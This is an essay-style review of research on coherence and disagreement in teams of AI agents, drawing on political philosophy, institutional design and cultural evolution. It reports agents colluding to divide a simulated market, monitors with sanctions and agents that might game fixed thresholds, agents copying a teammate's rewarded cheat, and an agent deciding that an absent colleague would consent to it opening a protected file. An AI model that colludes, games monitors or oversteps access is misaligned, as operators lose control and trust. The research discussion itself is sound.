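Wang and colleagues gave three agents different pieces of the evidence for each question. Interaction improved results for all seven models on the MuSiQue question set, by 0.02 to 0.04. On the 2Wiki set, it improved results for six models by 0.17 to 0.30 and worsened them for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 0.01. The 2Wiki gains were large partly because the design left an agent working alone without facts it needed. GPT-5.6 Terra answered no 2Wiki questions correctly unless its agents could exchange messages, in which case it answered all of them correctly.

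Better reasoning did not always lead to better answers. On MuSiQue, interaction improved GPT-5.6 Terra's coverage more than any other model's, but the model's score for correct answers fell by 2.5 points.

The researchers then had each agent send the others a short card with one fact from its evidence instead of its full reasoning. In tests with a Qwen and a Gemini model, this raised the answer score from 37% to 54% on MuSiQue and from 28% to 33% on 2Wiki, while the agents received less than a quarter as much text. Choosing cards according to what each agent seemed to lack worked no better on MuSiQue than choosing the same number at random. Passing on facts may work better than passing on conclusions because the recipient can use a fact in its own reasoning but can do little with a bare conclusion except adopt or ignore it.

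Agents can't easily meet this target just by agreeing, because if all three repeat the same mistake, their reasoning still doesn't match the reference. But somebody must know the right reasoning in advance, so the measure is more useful for choosing how agents communicate than for guiding them on a question nobody has answered.

### When agreement beats accuracy

Without a reference, a developer may be tempted to reward agreement instead. The trouble with this is easiest to see in a formula that combines individual error with a penalty for incoherence:

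Loss = E + λD

Here E is the share of agents that are wrong, D is the share of pairs of agents that contradict each other, and λ is the size of the penalty. A lower loss is better.

Suppose three agents report which of two buildings has a gas leak. Two can read the sensors and correctly say "north". The third says "south", and the developer cannot retrain it because it belongs to a contractor.

| Answers | E | D | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 2 |
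|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north, south | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| North, south, south | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| South, south, south | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If λ is above 1, the developer's two agents get the best available score by ignoring the sensors and saying "south". Three correct answers would score 0, but the developer cannot produce them.

The problem can arise without a stubborn agent. Suppose that three agents answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and that each agent is independently right 80% of the time. Any two agents then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions, so the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.32λ. If all three always say "yes", they are wrong half the time but never disagree, so their loss is 0.5, which is lower whenever λ is above about 0.94.

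Penalising violations of the laws of probability has the same weakness. The two election agents could avoid the penalty by each always answering 0.5, whatever the polls showed. In an open-ended setting, the developer often can't measure E and is left with only the penalty.

Language models sometimes behave like this even without a penalty. *ReConcile* (2023) gives an example in which several copies of ChatGPT begin a debate with the same wrong answer and keep it to the end.

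*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement and accuracy separately. Four simple simulated agents, not language models, searched for a target on a grid of 2,500 squares. Each agent could see only nearby squares, tracked the probability that the target was in each square of the grid, and moved toward the most likely one. A search succeeded if at least two agents reached the target within 200 steps.

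| What the agents sent | Successful searches | Failed searches that ended in agreement | Messages per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | not reported | 0 |
| Their best guess, at every step | 39% | 96% | 1,856 |
| Their likeliest squares, at every step | 64% | 99% | 1,537 |
| Their likeliest squares, after a large change in certainty | 73% | 6% | 19 |

When agents sent messages at every step, one agent's confident mistake could spread and come back to it as apparent confirmation. The group then counted the same evidence many times. Sending messages only after a large change in certainty mostly prevented this, although successful searches took slightly longer.

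Agents that constantly shared likely squares still did much better than agents that shared nothing, so agreement was not harmful in itself. But agreement was useless as a sign of success, because the agents also agreed in nearly all their failures. When they sent fewer messages, disagreement became a useful warning of failure. Language models don't combine probabilities with a fixed formula as these agents did, so the size of the effect may be quite different for them.

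### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Agents can also agree on the right answer and still hold beliefs that conflict. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One thinks that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. This conflict could matter if the next patient has a newly transplanted heart. Atropine works by blocking signals from a nerve that surgeons cut during the transplant, so it usually fails in these patients, and an agent with the wrong explanation might not expect that.

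In an experiment by Wang and Yang, three copies of a model answered about 1,000 medical questions, read one another's answers and revised their own. Among agents that agreed on an answer, contradictions between matched steps of reasoning fell from 10% to 4% on one set of questions and from 14% to 5% on the other. The agents seemed to agree more, but their reasoning became slightly less similar, a combination Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion.

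The evidence for the illusion is weaker than the example suggests. The measurements left out the roughly 15% of questions on which no two agents gave the same answer after the debate. Counting these as complete contradictions would turn the fall in contradictions into a rise. Dissimilar reasoning can also be compatible. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning in each of the two sets. They found different but compatible arguments in 23 and 18 cases, respectively, and conflicting facts in only 2 and 1.

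Wang and Yang's remedy requires every agent to state a claim, name the medical fact that supports it and say whether it accepts another agent's claim. This made the agents' reasoning much more similar, and somewhat closer to that of human experts. But accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with one model and 6 with another, though both changes could be due to chance. Among the 50 least similar cases, the different but compatible arguments disappeared, while those with conflicting facts rose to 12 and 15. Wang and Yang attribute that rise to the format exposing contradictions that vague wording had hidden. The format may therefore help find contradictions, but a developer who rewarded similarity would also discourage agents from finding independent reasons for the same conclusion.

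### Targets that copying cannot satisfy

One way to address these problems is to tie the target to evidence, as Thagard and Verbeurgt do by favouring observations. In the gas leak example, the developer could reward agents for matching the sensor readings and give coherence a smaller weight. Programming teams can use test results in the same way. But a broken sensor would lead every agent to the same mistake. Because observations can be wrong, Thagard and Verbeurgt allow the other elements to outweigh them.

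Anchors are harder to find for moral judgments. Thagard and Verbeurgt give the example of the judgment that people may eat some animals but not other people, which no experiment can confirm. They suggest that ethical judgments can gain some objectivity from the factual beliefs connected with them, but many coherent moralities could still oppose one another.

A developer can also penalise contradiction instead of disagreement, and apply the penalty only to conclusions that the team will act on. The agents investigating the leak could then keep their separate answers and take a majority vote. "North, north, south" produces the single correct conclusion "north", with no error or contradiction, so its loss is 0 for any λ. Three votes for "south" have a loss of 1, so the agents no longer gain by ignoring the sensors. The same change helps with the yes-or-no questions, where a majority of three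 independent agents is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 50% for three agents that always say "yes". Majority votes on linked questions can still contradict one another, so a penalty on the final conclusions is still useful.

Keeping a record of dissent also helps. A different paper, also called *The Consistency Illusion*, argues that disagreement about values may reflect real uncertainty, which a system should report instead of removing. It sorts decisions about online content by whether the agents reached the same verdict and whether their reasoning was similar. In 118 of 600 cases, the agents agreed on the verdict for very different reasons, so a log of verdicts alone would have made these cases look settled. This sorting identified the most disputed cases better than measuring differences in reasoning alone, so an operator could use it to decide which cases to send to a person. Keeping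 the record takes time, and it does little good if nobody reads it.

### Constraints that nobody knows

All of these remedies are weaker when nobody knows which judgments have to fit together. In the outage example, if nobody has recorded that Release and Network are rival explanations, the team can accept all five judgments and score 18 out of 18. With that constraint recorded, the best possible score was 20 out of 22. Like the compositional residual, this score improves when a link is missing.

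If the agents that make the judgments also list the constraints, they have an incentive to list fewer, because that can improve their coherence score. A separate agent could be rewarded for each real missing constraint it finds, but someone would have to check that the constraints are real, because false ones also do harm.

Rules have a similar problem in unforeseen situations. He and colleagues define the ideal wording as the one that minimises disagreement in the worst possible situation. Because nobody can list every situation, their experiments instead minimised average disagreement over a sample of conversations. Judges who interpret a rule the same way in ordinary conversations may still disagree about it in an unusual one, where a clear rule could matter most.

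As in voting, the order of the questions can affect the result. Thagard and Verbeurgt warn that a method that settles elements one at a time may accept the weaker of two hypotheses because it came first. If the outage team starts by accepting Network and then considers Alarm, Release, Timing and Rollback in turn, it will reject Release and end with the diagnosis that scores 19 instead of the one that scores 20. The team could correct this by reconsidering everything whenever a new judgment arrives, but by then an engineer may have spent the night replacing network equipment.

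## What political philosophy says about unity and disagreement

A developer who trains agents for coherence assumes that the group's judgments ought to fit together. Political philosophers have long argued about when a society's judgments ought to. Citizens disagree about justice, and probably always will, but they still have to live under one set of laws. Some philosophers want those laws to follow a single consistent set of principles. Others ask only for a fair way of making them, or for terms that everyone can accept.

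### Compromises that split a principle

Ronald Dworkin made the case for consistency in *Law's Empire* (1986). Suppose a country is divided about abortion, and its parliament compromises by banning abortion for women born in even-numbered years and allowing it for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin called such laws "checkerboard" laws. Each side gets its way about half the time, yet almost everybody finds the idea outrageous.

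The objection is hard to explain. The procedure gives both sides some influence, which seems fair. Someone who thinks the ban unjust should also prefer a law that spares half of the women to one that spares none. Dworkin compared this to rescuing prisoners from torture, where we should save some if we can't save all, even if luck decides which ones. He concluded that the objection rests on a separate political virtue, which he called integrity. A state lacks integrity when it has to endorse a principle to justify some of its actions and reject the same principle to justify others.

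Integrity allows arbitrary lines where no principle is at stake. A city may ban parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days, for example. Integrity also applies only within a political community, so American states can have different accident laws without violating it.

A team of AI agents could produce a checkerboard by accident. Suppose an insurer uses many copies of a model to decide whether customers who missed a deadline because of illness may still claim. If the copies respond to how each request is worded, two customers with the same illness will get different answers, and no principle of the insurer's will explain both. The sensitivity to wording that Libert and colleagues found makes this a realistic worry. Unlike Dworkin's parliament, the insurer doesn't intend the split at first, but it is choosing the split if it knows about it and carries on.

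### One law without one opinion

Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. He argues that a law earns respect partly because it lets people act together while they still disagree. Majority voting suits these circumstances because it gives each person's opinion as much weight as possible while counting everyone's equally.

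People who lose a vote on a law have to obey it, but they don't have to change their minds. The winners may not agree on much either. Waldron argues that the members of a large legislature may share nothing except the words they voted for, so it is a mistake to look behind the text for a single intention. Similarly, if three agents approve a plan for three different reasons, a fourth agent can only guess what the team intended.

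Waldron also doubts that a group can escape disagreement by referring the question to a wiser body, because judges disagree about rights too and settle their disagreements by voting. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes Justice William Brennan's remark that the first rule of the US Supreme Court is to be able to count to five, a majority of the justices. Similarly, if an operator sends a team's disputes to a panel of model judges, the disputes are still settled by a vote, now among the judges.

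With voting, however, successive majorities can pass laws that rest on conflicting principles, even if nobody wanted the inconsistency. To address this, Dworkin argued that judges should interpret the law, as far as possible, as if a single author had written all of it. A team of agents could use both ideas by voting to end each argument and assigning one member to check whether past decisions still fit together.

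### When a group becomes an agent

List and Pettit went further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that some groups are agents themselves. An agent acts on its goals in light of its beliefs, and it can't do this reliably if those beliefs contradict one another. Majority views on linked questions can contradict one another, so a group can't adopt the majority view on every question if it is to be an agent. One solution is to treat each vote as provisional. If a new vote conflicts with earlier ones, the members decide together which to give up.

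The three software reviewers described earlier could use this procedure. Suppose someone points out that their vote against release contradicts their verdicts on the tests and the licence, and the team keeps those two verdicts because the developers have already relied on them. The team now favours release, although most of its members don't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment on a question can't be inferred from its members' judgments on that question alone. Pettit describes such groups as having minds of their own.

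Individualists think this posits an unnecessary group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* presents the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's reply that each member simply intends to support whatever the agreed procedure produces. It also argues that a group mind would have coherent reasons for its decisions, so the confusing precedents created by the Supreme Court's dilemmas are evidence against one. The paper concludes that the dilemma is a problem of institutional design, not evidence of a new kind of mind. That seems right about the Court, but the Court lets its contradictions stand, so its example is weaker evidence against List and Pettit's claim about groups that correct theirs.

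Whichever side is right, the idea gives us a practical way to test an AI team, by checking whether anything in it notices contradictions and reopens the decisions behind them. Krishnan's five office agents had no step for doing this, so their company was more like five agents sharing a filing system than one agent. Kotawala's projection program does some of this, but it repairs only the links that someone has declared.

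A self-correcting group makes it harder to say who is to blame. Suppose the reviewers' team releases the software and the data turns out to be unlicensed. Agent 2 had rejected the licence, Agent 3 had voted against release, and Agent 1 could not have released anything alone. Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) opens with a similar case, the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, in which 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts could not identify individuals seriously enough at fault. List and Pettit would hold the group itself responsible if it faced a choice between good and bad options, could judge them, and controlled what it did.

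That works for a ferry company, which can pay compensation and change its practices. A team of AI agents has no money and its operator can delete it, so blaming the team would mostly give the operator an excuse. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that identifiable people or organisations should answer for the agents they operate, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. In the software example, the company that set up the team and chose its voting rule would be responsible.

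### The same terms for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a society can be stable if its citizens will never share a religion or a philosophy. He argued that disagreement is a normal result of free thought, because evidence is complicated and people's different experiences lead them to weigh it differently. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines endorse the same basic terms for their own reasons. A religious believer may support freedom of worship because they think forced faith is worthless, while a secular liberal may support it because they think people should run their own lives.

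Full agreement in values would require one side to convert the other, but an overlapping consensus doesn't. Both sides think its terms are right, so each would keep them even if it became dominant. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to get something better. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century often tolerated each other in this way.

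Suppose agents for three companies agree to delete shared customer records after 90 days. One company's policy is to protect privacy, the second wants to keep a promise to its customers, and the third wants to save on storage. If storage becomes free, only the third has a reason to leave the agreement. An operator who read only the signed text couldn't tell which company's support was fragile.

Different reasons can also lead to different readings of the same terms, much as three explanations of atropine can lead to different treatment for a heart-transplant patient. The privacy company may think the 90-day rule doesn't cover anonymised copies of the records, while the promise-keeping company may think it does. Rawls expected this difficulty, so his consensus covers both the terms and shared standards for arguing about them. He also limited it to the basic structure of a society and to doctrines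 that are willing to cooperate fairly, and never meant it to settle every decision a team makes.

### Must rational agents agree in the end?

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on AI alignment depends on the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

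The main example Leibo and colleagues discuss is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. On this view, present disagreements are mostly mistakes, whereas Leibo and colleagues would treat them as permanent conflicts to manage. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large quilt out of different patches, rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly. A legislature works this way when rival parties follow its procedures without sharing one another's values.

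They propose four principles for AI systems:

- Systems should know the context they are working in.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Many overlapping authorities should share control, from users to regulators.

A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be wrong from a technical-support assistant, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for every setting produces systems that are bland in some settings and inappropriate in others. They also worry that anyone who claims to have found the one correct ethics will feel entitled to impose it.

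Their evidence is that people still disagree despite more education, information and time to think. A defender of convergence can correctly reply that nobody has ever had unlimited time and information, so this is weak evidence about ideal conditions. But for the same reason, nobody can observe what ideal reasoners would agree on, which makes their agreement a poor guide for a system in use today. Yudkowsky's proposal is also more cautious than the axiom suggests, because the AI would act only where people's improved wishes agree.

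The argument is least convincing when Leibo and colleagues extend it to facts, which they treat as governed by local standards of evidence. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, but a construction team can't manage a disagreement about the length of a beam by letting each agent keep its own answer.

Leibo and colleagues criticize Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together, as one of the attempts to see a deep truth. But like them, Rawls takes lasting disagreement for granted in his idea of an overlapping consensus. They differ from him mainly in requiring less for unity. They think a society can hold together through coercion, self-interest or habit, even if many people only behave as though they accept its rules. Rawls would call much of that a *modus vivendi*.

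### Simulating a bargain

Contractualists hold that people with different values should follow the terms they would agree to in a fair negotiation. Actually negotiating every decision would be far too slow, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems use faster approximations. An agent might apply a standing rule, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or simulate the bargain the affected people would strike.

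To choose between these methods, an agent would compare their expected value:

Value = (gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × …) − cost of the method

The mathematician John Nash proposed comparing bargains by multiplying together each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. This method favours balanced bargains. Gains of 4 and 4 multiply to 16, while gains of 7 and 2 multiply to 14, even though their sum is larger.

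Suppose that following a rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a bargain takes 4, and that a method's value is the product of the two gains minus the effort. In a routine case, both methods produce gains of 2 and 3, so the rule is worth 5 and the simulation 2. In an unusual case, the simulation finds a bargain with gains of 4 and 5, so it is worth 16, while the rule is still worth 5.

One weakness of the formula is that its answer can depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. If the simulation raises the gains only from 2 and 3 to 2 and 4, it is worth 4, and the rule is still better at 5. But if the first person's gains are measured in units a tenth of the size, 2 becomes 20, and the rule is worth 59 and the simulation 76, although nothing about the case has changed. The problem comes from subtracting a cost from Nash's product, since a change of units never changes which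 bargain has the largest product. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

They tested the idea on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini with 240 cases, such as whether an agent should open a protected file that belongs to a colleague it can't reach. In half the cases, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. In the other half, it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker. Models that had to follow rules did badly on the first kind of case. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but used the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between, and this helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

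These results show that a prompt can make a model spend more effort where it matters, but they are weaker evidence that the model reaches the right moral answer. Levine and colleagues counted an answer as right if it produced mutual benefit, and the bargaining prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights. Someone who thinks an agent should never open a private file without permission would mark half of the answers differently. Letting an agent decide that an absent person would have consented is also dangerous, especially if the agent has a use for what is in the file.

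### Rules, monitoring and sanctions

A bargain is of little use if the agents can gain by ignoring it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that developers can't rely on training to make agents obey, because capable agents may develop goals of their own or treat written rules as optional. They propose designing the agents' surroundings so that obedience is the best choice for an agent whatever it wants. To do this, they use a public set of rules that states what agents may do, what a monitor watches and what happens to agents that break the rules.

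In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. The agents running the firms couldn't talk to each other, but they often divided the market, with each firm dominating one product. In such a market, the group ought not to act as a single agent.

Some pairs of agents had no rules against collusion, and some had a written ban. For others, a program checked the market each round and moved offenders from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and finally to a temporary suspension. Firms that went back to competing could get these penalties lifted. In theory, if dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 and the monitor has a 25% chance of catching it, the penalty has to cost the firm at least 400 to deter it.

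| Conditions (90 runs each) | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.0 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 6% | 1.8 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and with GPT-5 Mini the average score rose from 2.9 to 3.6. Monitoring and penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models, but this took frequent intervention, with at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

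The result may also look better than it is, because the monitor penalised the same two things the score measured: how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised. If both firms had cut their output of both products equally, customers would have paid more but the score would have stayed low. Profits fell by about 16%, but the fines account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market is a narrow test.

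Preventing cheating may work better than punishing it. In another simulated market, described in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents could hand a trade to a mediator that guaranteed both sides would deliver. This outperformed fines and courts that acted after an agent had cheated. It also led to 8,330 trades, compared with 2,717 under contracts that took several steps to use.

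Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, warn that sanctions alone don't make an institution. Agents that share computing power or a code library can overuse it, as villagers can overgraze a common field, but harsh penalties may set off rounds of retaliation. Truong and colleagues want sanctions to be legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and want researchers to test each model together with the rules it works under. They propose experiments but have no results yet.

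No set of rules can cover every situation. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that if the rules can't distinguish all the situations that matter, some welfare is lost under any shared mechanism. Suppose a rule assigns a computer to one of two agents but can't take account of whose job is urgent. An urgent job is worth 10 and a routine one 2, and either agent is equally likely to have the urgent one. The average result is 6 whichever agent the rule favours. Agents that care about each other's results could raise it to 10 by letting the one with the urgent job use the computer.

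This is a serious objection to relying on institutions alone, particularly in an open-ended setting. But it doesn't show that good intentions can replace rules. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests six models in four social dilemmas, cautions that simple ways of making models more considerate may fail when models face real incentives and become more capable.

### How much unity is enough?

These philosophers and researchers disagree less than they seem to, because they often mean different kinds of unity. Dworkin wants a state's decisions to be consistent in principle but expects its citizens to keep arguing. Waldron wants one decision at a time. Neither wants every citizen to hold the same opinion.

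The distinction between decisions and opinions matters for AI teams too. A journal needs one decision on each paper, but it loses something if its reviewers all think alike. Törnberg recommends that AI reviewers of scientific work come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and that they record their assessments before seeing one another's. He would also separate whether a finding is sound from how much attention it deserves, which would let reviewers agree to publish a result that most of them find dull.

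A harder dispute is whether to resolve disagreements over values or only contain them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and institutions to serve what people value without imposing one idea of a good life. They object that a list of preferences can show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, but not why. They argue that if systems recorded the reasons, people could debate the disagreement and perhaps settle it. This is more hopeful than the view of Leibo and colleagues, though Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

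Local variation raises the question of where one community ends and another begins. If two towns choose different rules for their assistants, Dworkin would see two communities that can each have integrity, but he would see a checkerboard if one bank's assistants treated identical customers differently. The case of a global social network that enforces different speech rules in different countries is less clear. It may be respecting each country's right to decide, or it may be one company acting on principles it rejects elsewhere. Measuring how much its agents agree would not show which of these is true.

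### Copies, interests and consent

Some of these arguments are weaker for AI agents than for people, partly because an operator can copy an agent. Waldron defends majority voting as a way to respect each person equally, but an operator with a thousand copies of an agent would win every vote without deserving any more respect. Sanctions are also less effective, because an operator can replace a suspended agent with a copy that has a clean record. Törnberg suggests attaching rights and duties to operators instead. In his proposed system for scientific journals, operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews and spend them when their agents submit papers.

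Because agents can be copied, researchers can test the same population under two constitutions and compare the results, which no government can do with its citizens. Törnberg proposes a close version of this experiment, using matched populations of agents.

Agents also have no settled interests of their own. A citizen has interests before any negotiation begins, while an agent's goals may come from a prompt that somebody can rewrite in a minute. The fines in the market experiment mattered to the agents because they were instructed to maximise profit, and might not have deterred agents with another goal. For the same reason, a bargain between agents is only as fair as the instructions behind it. The gains that count should therefore be those of the people affected, as in the cases that Levine and colleagues used.

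Finally, agents never consented to the terms. Most citizens didn't choose their society either, but they can criticise its rules, vote to change them and sometimes leave. Rawls's consensus has moral weight because people could refuse the terms and don't. A developer can train every agent to endorse any terms it prefers, so the agents' unanimous support wouldn't be evidence that the terms are fair. Truong and colleagues argue that as long as humans bear the consequences of what AI systems do, humans should have a say in the values built into the agents' institutions, even if AI systems eventually design and run those institutions.

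## Cultural evolution as a source of shared norms

Political philosophers discuss laws, bargains and penalties, which somebody has to write, but people also follow many norms that nobody designed. For example, most people in a given place stand about the same distance from strangers and notice when somebody doesn't. Groups of AI agents might acquire norms in the same way, including norms for situations that no designer foresaw.

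### How a norm can develop without a designer

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson developed much of the theory of cultural evolution. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes their definition of culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from one another, for example by teaching and imitation. Culture evolves when people do things in different ways (variation), others learn those ways from them (transmission), and some ways spread more than others (selection).

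*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* gives the example of arrowheads. Makers vary the shape a little, on purpose or by accident. If people copy the most successful hunters, a better shape spreads, and the next makers start from it. This doesn't require anyone to die or to be very clever. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes the theory, many people of ordinary intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can produce things that no single genius could.

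Cultural evolution can also produce practices that nobody understands. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich about manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this. A cook who only boiled the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent the stomach trouble, and would reasonably conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. Years later, her family would develop chronic cyanide poisoning.

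Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, because the people who follow them can't easily tell what each step does. Copying every step is therefore safer. In experiments, children and adults who watch someone get a reward out of a box copy even the pointless steps, including after the researchers have told them not to.

Another of Henrich's examples is a practice that may depend on people misunderstanding it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador decided where to look for caribou by heating a shoulder blade and reading the cracks as a map. Henrich suggests that the cracks were a crude way to choose at random, which stopped hunters from returning to places the caribou had learned to avoid. A hunter who found out that the bones predicted nothing might have gone back to following hunches. This explanation is only a conjecture, but it raises a problem with letting AI agents evolve their own norms,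 because a norm that works is hard to tell apart from a useless habit if nobody can explain why it works.

### What punishment can keep in place

Processing manioc benefits the family that does it. Cooperative norms are harder to explain because the person who follows the norm pays for it and somebody else benefits. Evolutionary game theorists study this problem with replicator dynamics, in which a way of behaving becomes more common if it earns more than the average:

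new share = old share × (its payoff ÷ the average payoff)

Suppose agents work in changing pairs, and the norm is to test work before handing it to a partner. Every agent starts a round with 5 points. An agent that tests its work loses 1 point, and its partner gains 3. If a share x of the agents follow the norm, followers score 4 + 3x on average and the others score 5 + 3x. With 60% following, followers score 5.8, the others score 6.8, and the overall average is 6.2. If each behavior spreads in proportion to its average score, the share of followers drops to 0.6 × 5.8 ÷ 6.2, or 56%, and it keeps dropping because followers always score 1 point less.

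Now suppose that followers also punish partners that hand over untested work. Each punishment takes 3 points from the partner and 1 point from the follower. Followers then earn 3 + 4x, and the others earn 5 whatever x is, so followers earn more once more than half of the agents follow the norm.

| | Followers at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 60% | 21% | 3% |
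| Punishment | 60% | 88% | 99% |
| Punishment | 40% | 8% | under 1% |

Whether the norm survives also depends on how many points an agent loses by punishing. If punishing took 3 points from the punisher instead of 1, the norm would need the support of more than two-thirds of the agents to survive.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an agent can test its own work and leave the punishing to others. Whenever it meets an agent that breaks the norm, it keeps the point a punisher would lose, so it never does worse than the punishers. If enough agents do this, agents can again gain by skipping tests. One solution is to also punish agents that fail to punish norm-breakers.

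A worse problem is that the norm's benefit doesn't affect the comparison between followers and non-followers. The 3 points go to an agent's partner, so both groups receive them equally. Suppose the norm instead required agents to pad every handover with boilerplate, so that the writer and the reader each lose 1 point. With the same punishment, this norm also survives once more than half of the agents follow it. When all of them do, each earns 3 points a round, compared with 7 under the testing norm and 5 with no norm.

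Boyd and Richerson found the same thing in a model whose punishers also punished those who did not punish. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, their result shows that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, cooperative or not. So punishment can explain why a norm lasts, but not why it is good.

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, attribute that to competition between groups. A group whose members earn 7 can outgrow or conquer a group whose members earn 3, or the poorer group may copy it. This requires groups to stay different from one another. Genetic differences between groups tend to disappear when people move and intermarry, but cultural differences can last because newcomers often take up local customs.

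Two papers dispute parts of this account. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* doubts that people punish those who merely fail to punish, and argues that modest punishment of free riders can explain a lot of cooperation by itself. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, agrees that cultural groups compete, but thinks people don't adopt their group's norms unquestioningly and seem to evaluate and reshape them to suit their own interests. If Smith is right, human norms are partly designed, and a developer who relied on selection alone would leave out the deliberate reshaping that helped make those norms bearable.

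### How agents learn what is appropriate

In the example with points, each agent either follows the norm or doesn't. A real agent also has to work out what the norm is and whether it applies. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain how people do this.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything somebody says or does to convey approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a fine. A behaviour is a norm when there is a convention, shared even among strangers, of approving of it or disapproving of its opposite. People can state explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, but they follow implicit norms, such as how close to stand, without being able to give a standard rule.

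Leibo and colleagues suggest that people choose what to do roughly as a language model chooses the next word, a process they call predictive pattern completion. For example, a new employee sees colleagues thank those who arrive early for meetings and fall silent when somebody arrives late. The employee then arrives early for the next meeting because that continues the pattern, without needing to weigh the costs and benefits. Sanctions matter because they become part of the experience people draw on to complete later patterns. Leibo and colleagues offer this as a useful way to model people, not as proof of how the brain works.

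A team of AI agents could coordinate in this way without sharing values. Suppose one agent cares most about speed and another about security. Both can read in the team's log that whenever an agent changed the main program without running the tests, a colleague reversed the change and complained. Both will probably run the tests before making their own changes. They still disagree about how much speed matters, but each can predict what the other will do. Leibo and colleagues think societies cope with lasting disagreement in much the same way.

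Language models have a head start because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. They can already tell that a cleaning robot may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a mobile phone. AI safety researchers once worried about how to specify this distinction. But models don't always act on the norms they have learned. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't proof, though the models did not tend to use this knowledge without prompting.

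Pattern completion also reproduces bad patterns. The agents that copied a teammate's accepted cheat were repeating what they had seen the system reward. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

### Breeding a constitution

A developer can evolve norms deliberately instead of waiting for them to emerge. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this for a small simulated society in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, occupied a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Three had to collect wood for a shelter, and three had to collect stone and gems for a market. Each agent could see only the squares around it, and could send messages, share, steal and attack. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so no more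 than two of the six could survive.

All the agents followed the same constitution, a short list of rules, which the researchers scored as follows:

Score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the share of projects the agents completed, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict is the frequency of aggressive acts, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative result counts as 0. At most a third of the agents can survive, so the highest possible score is 0.6.

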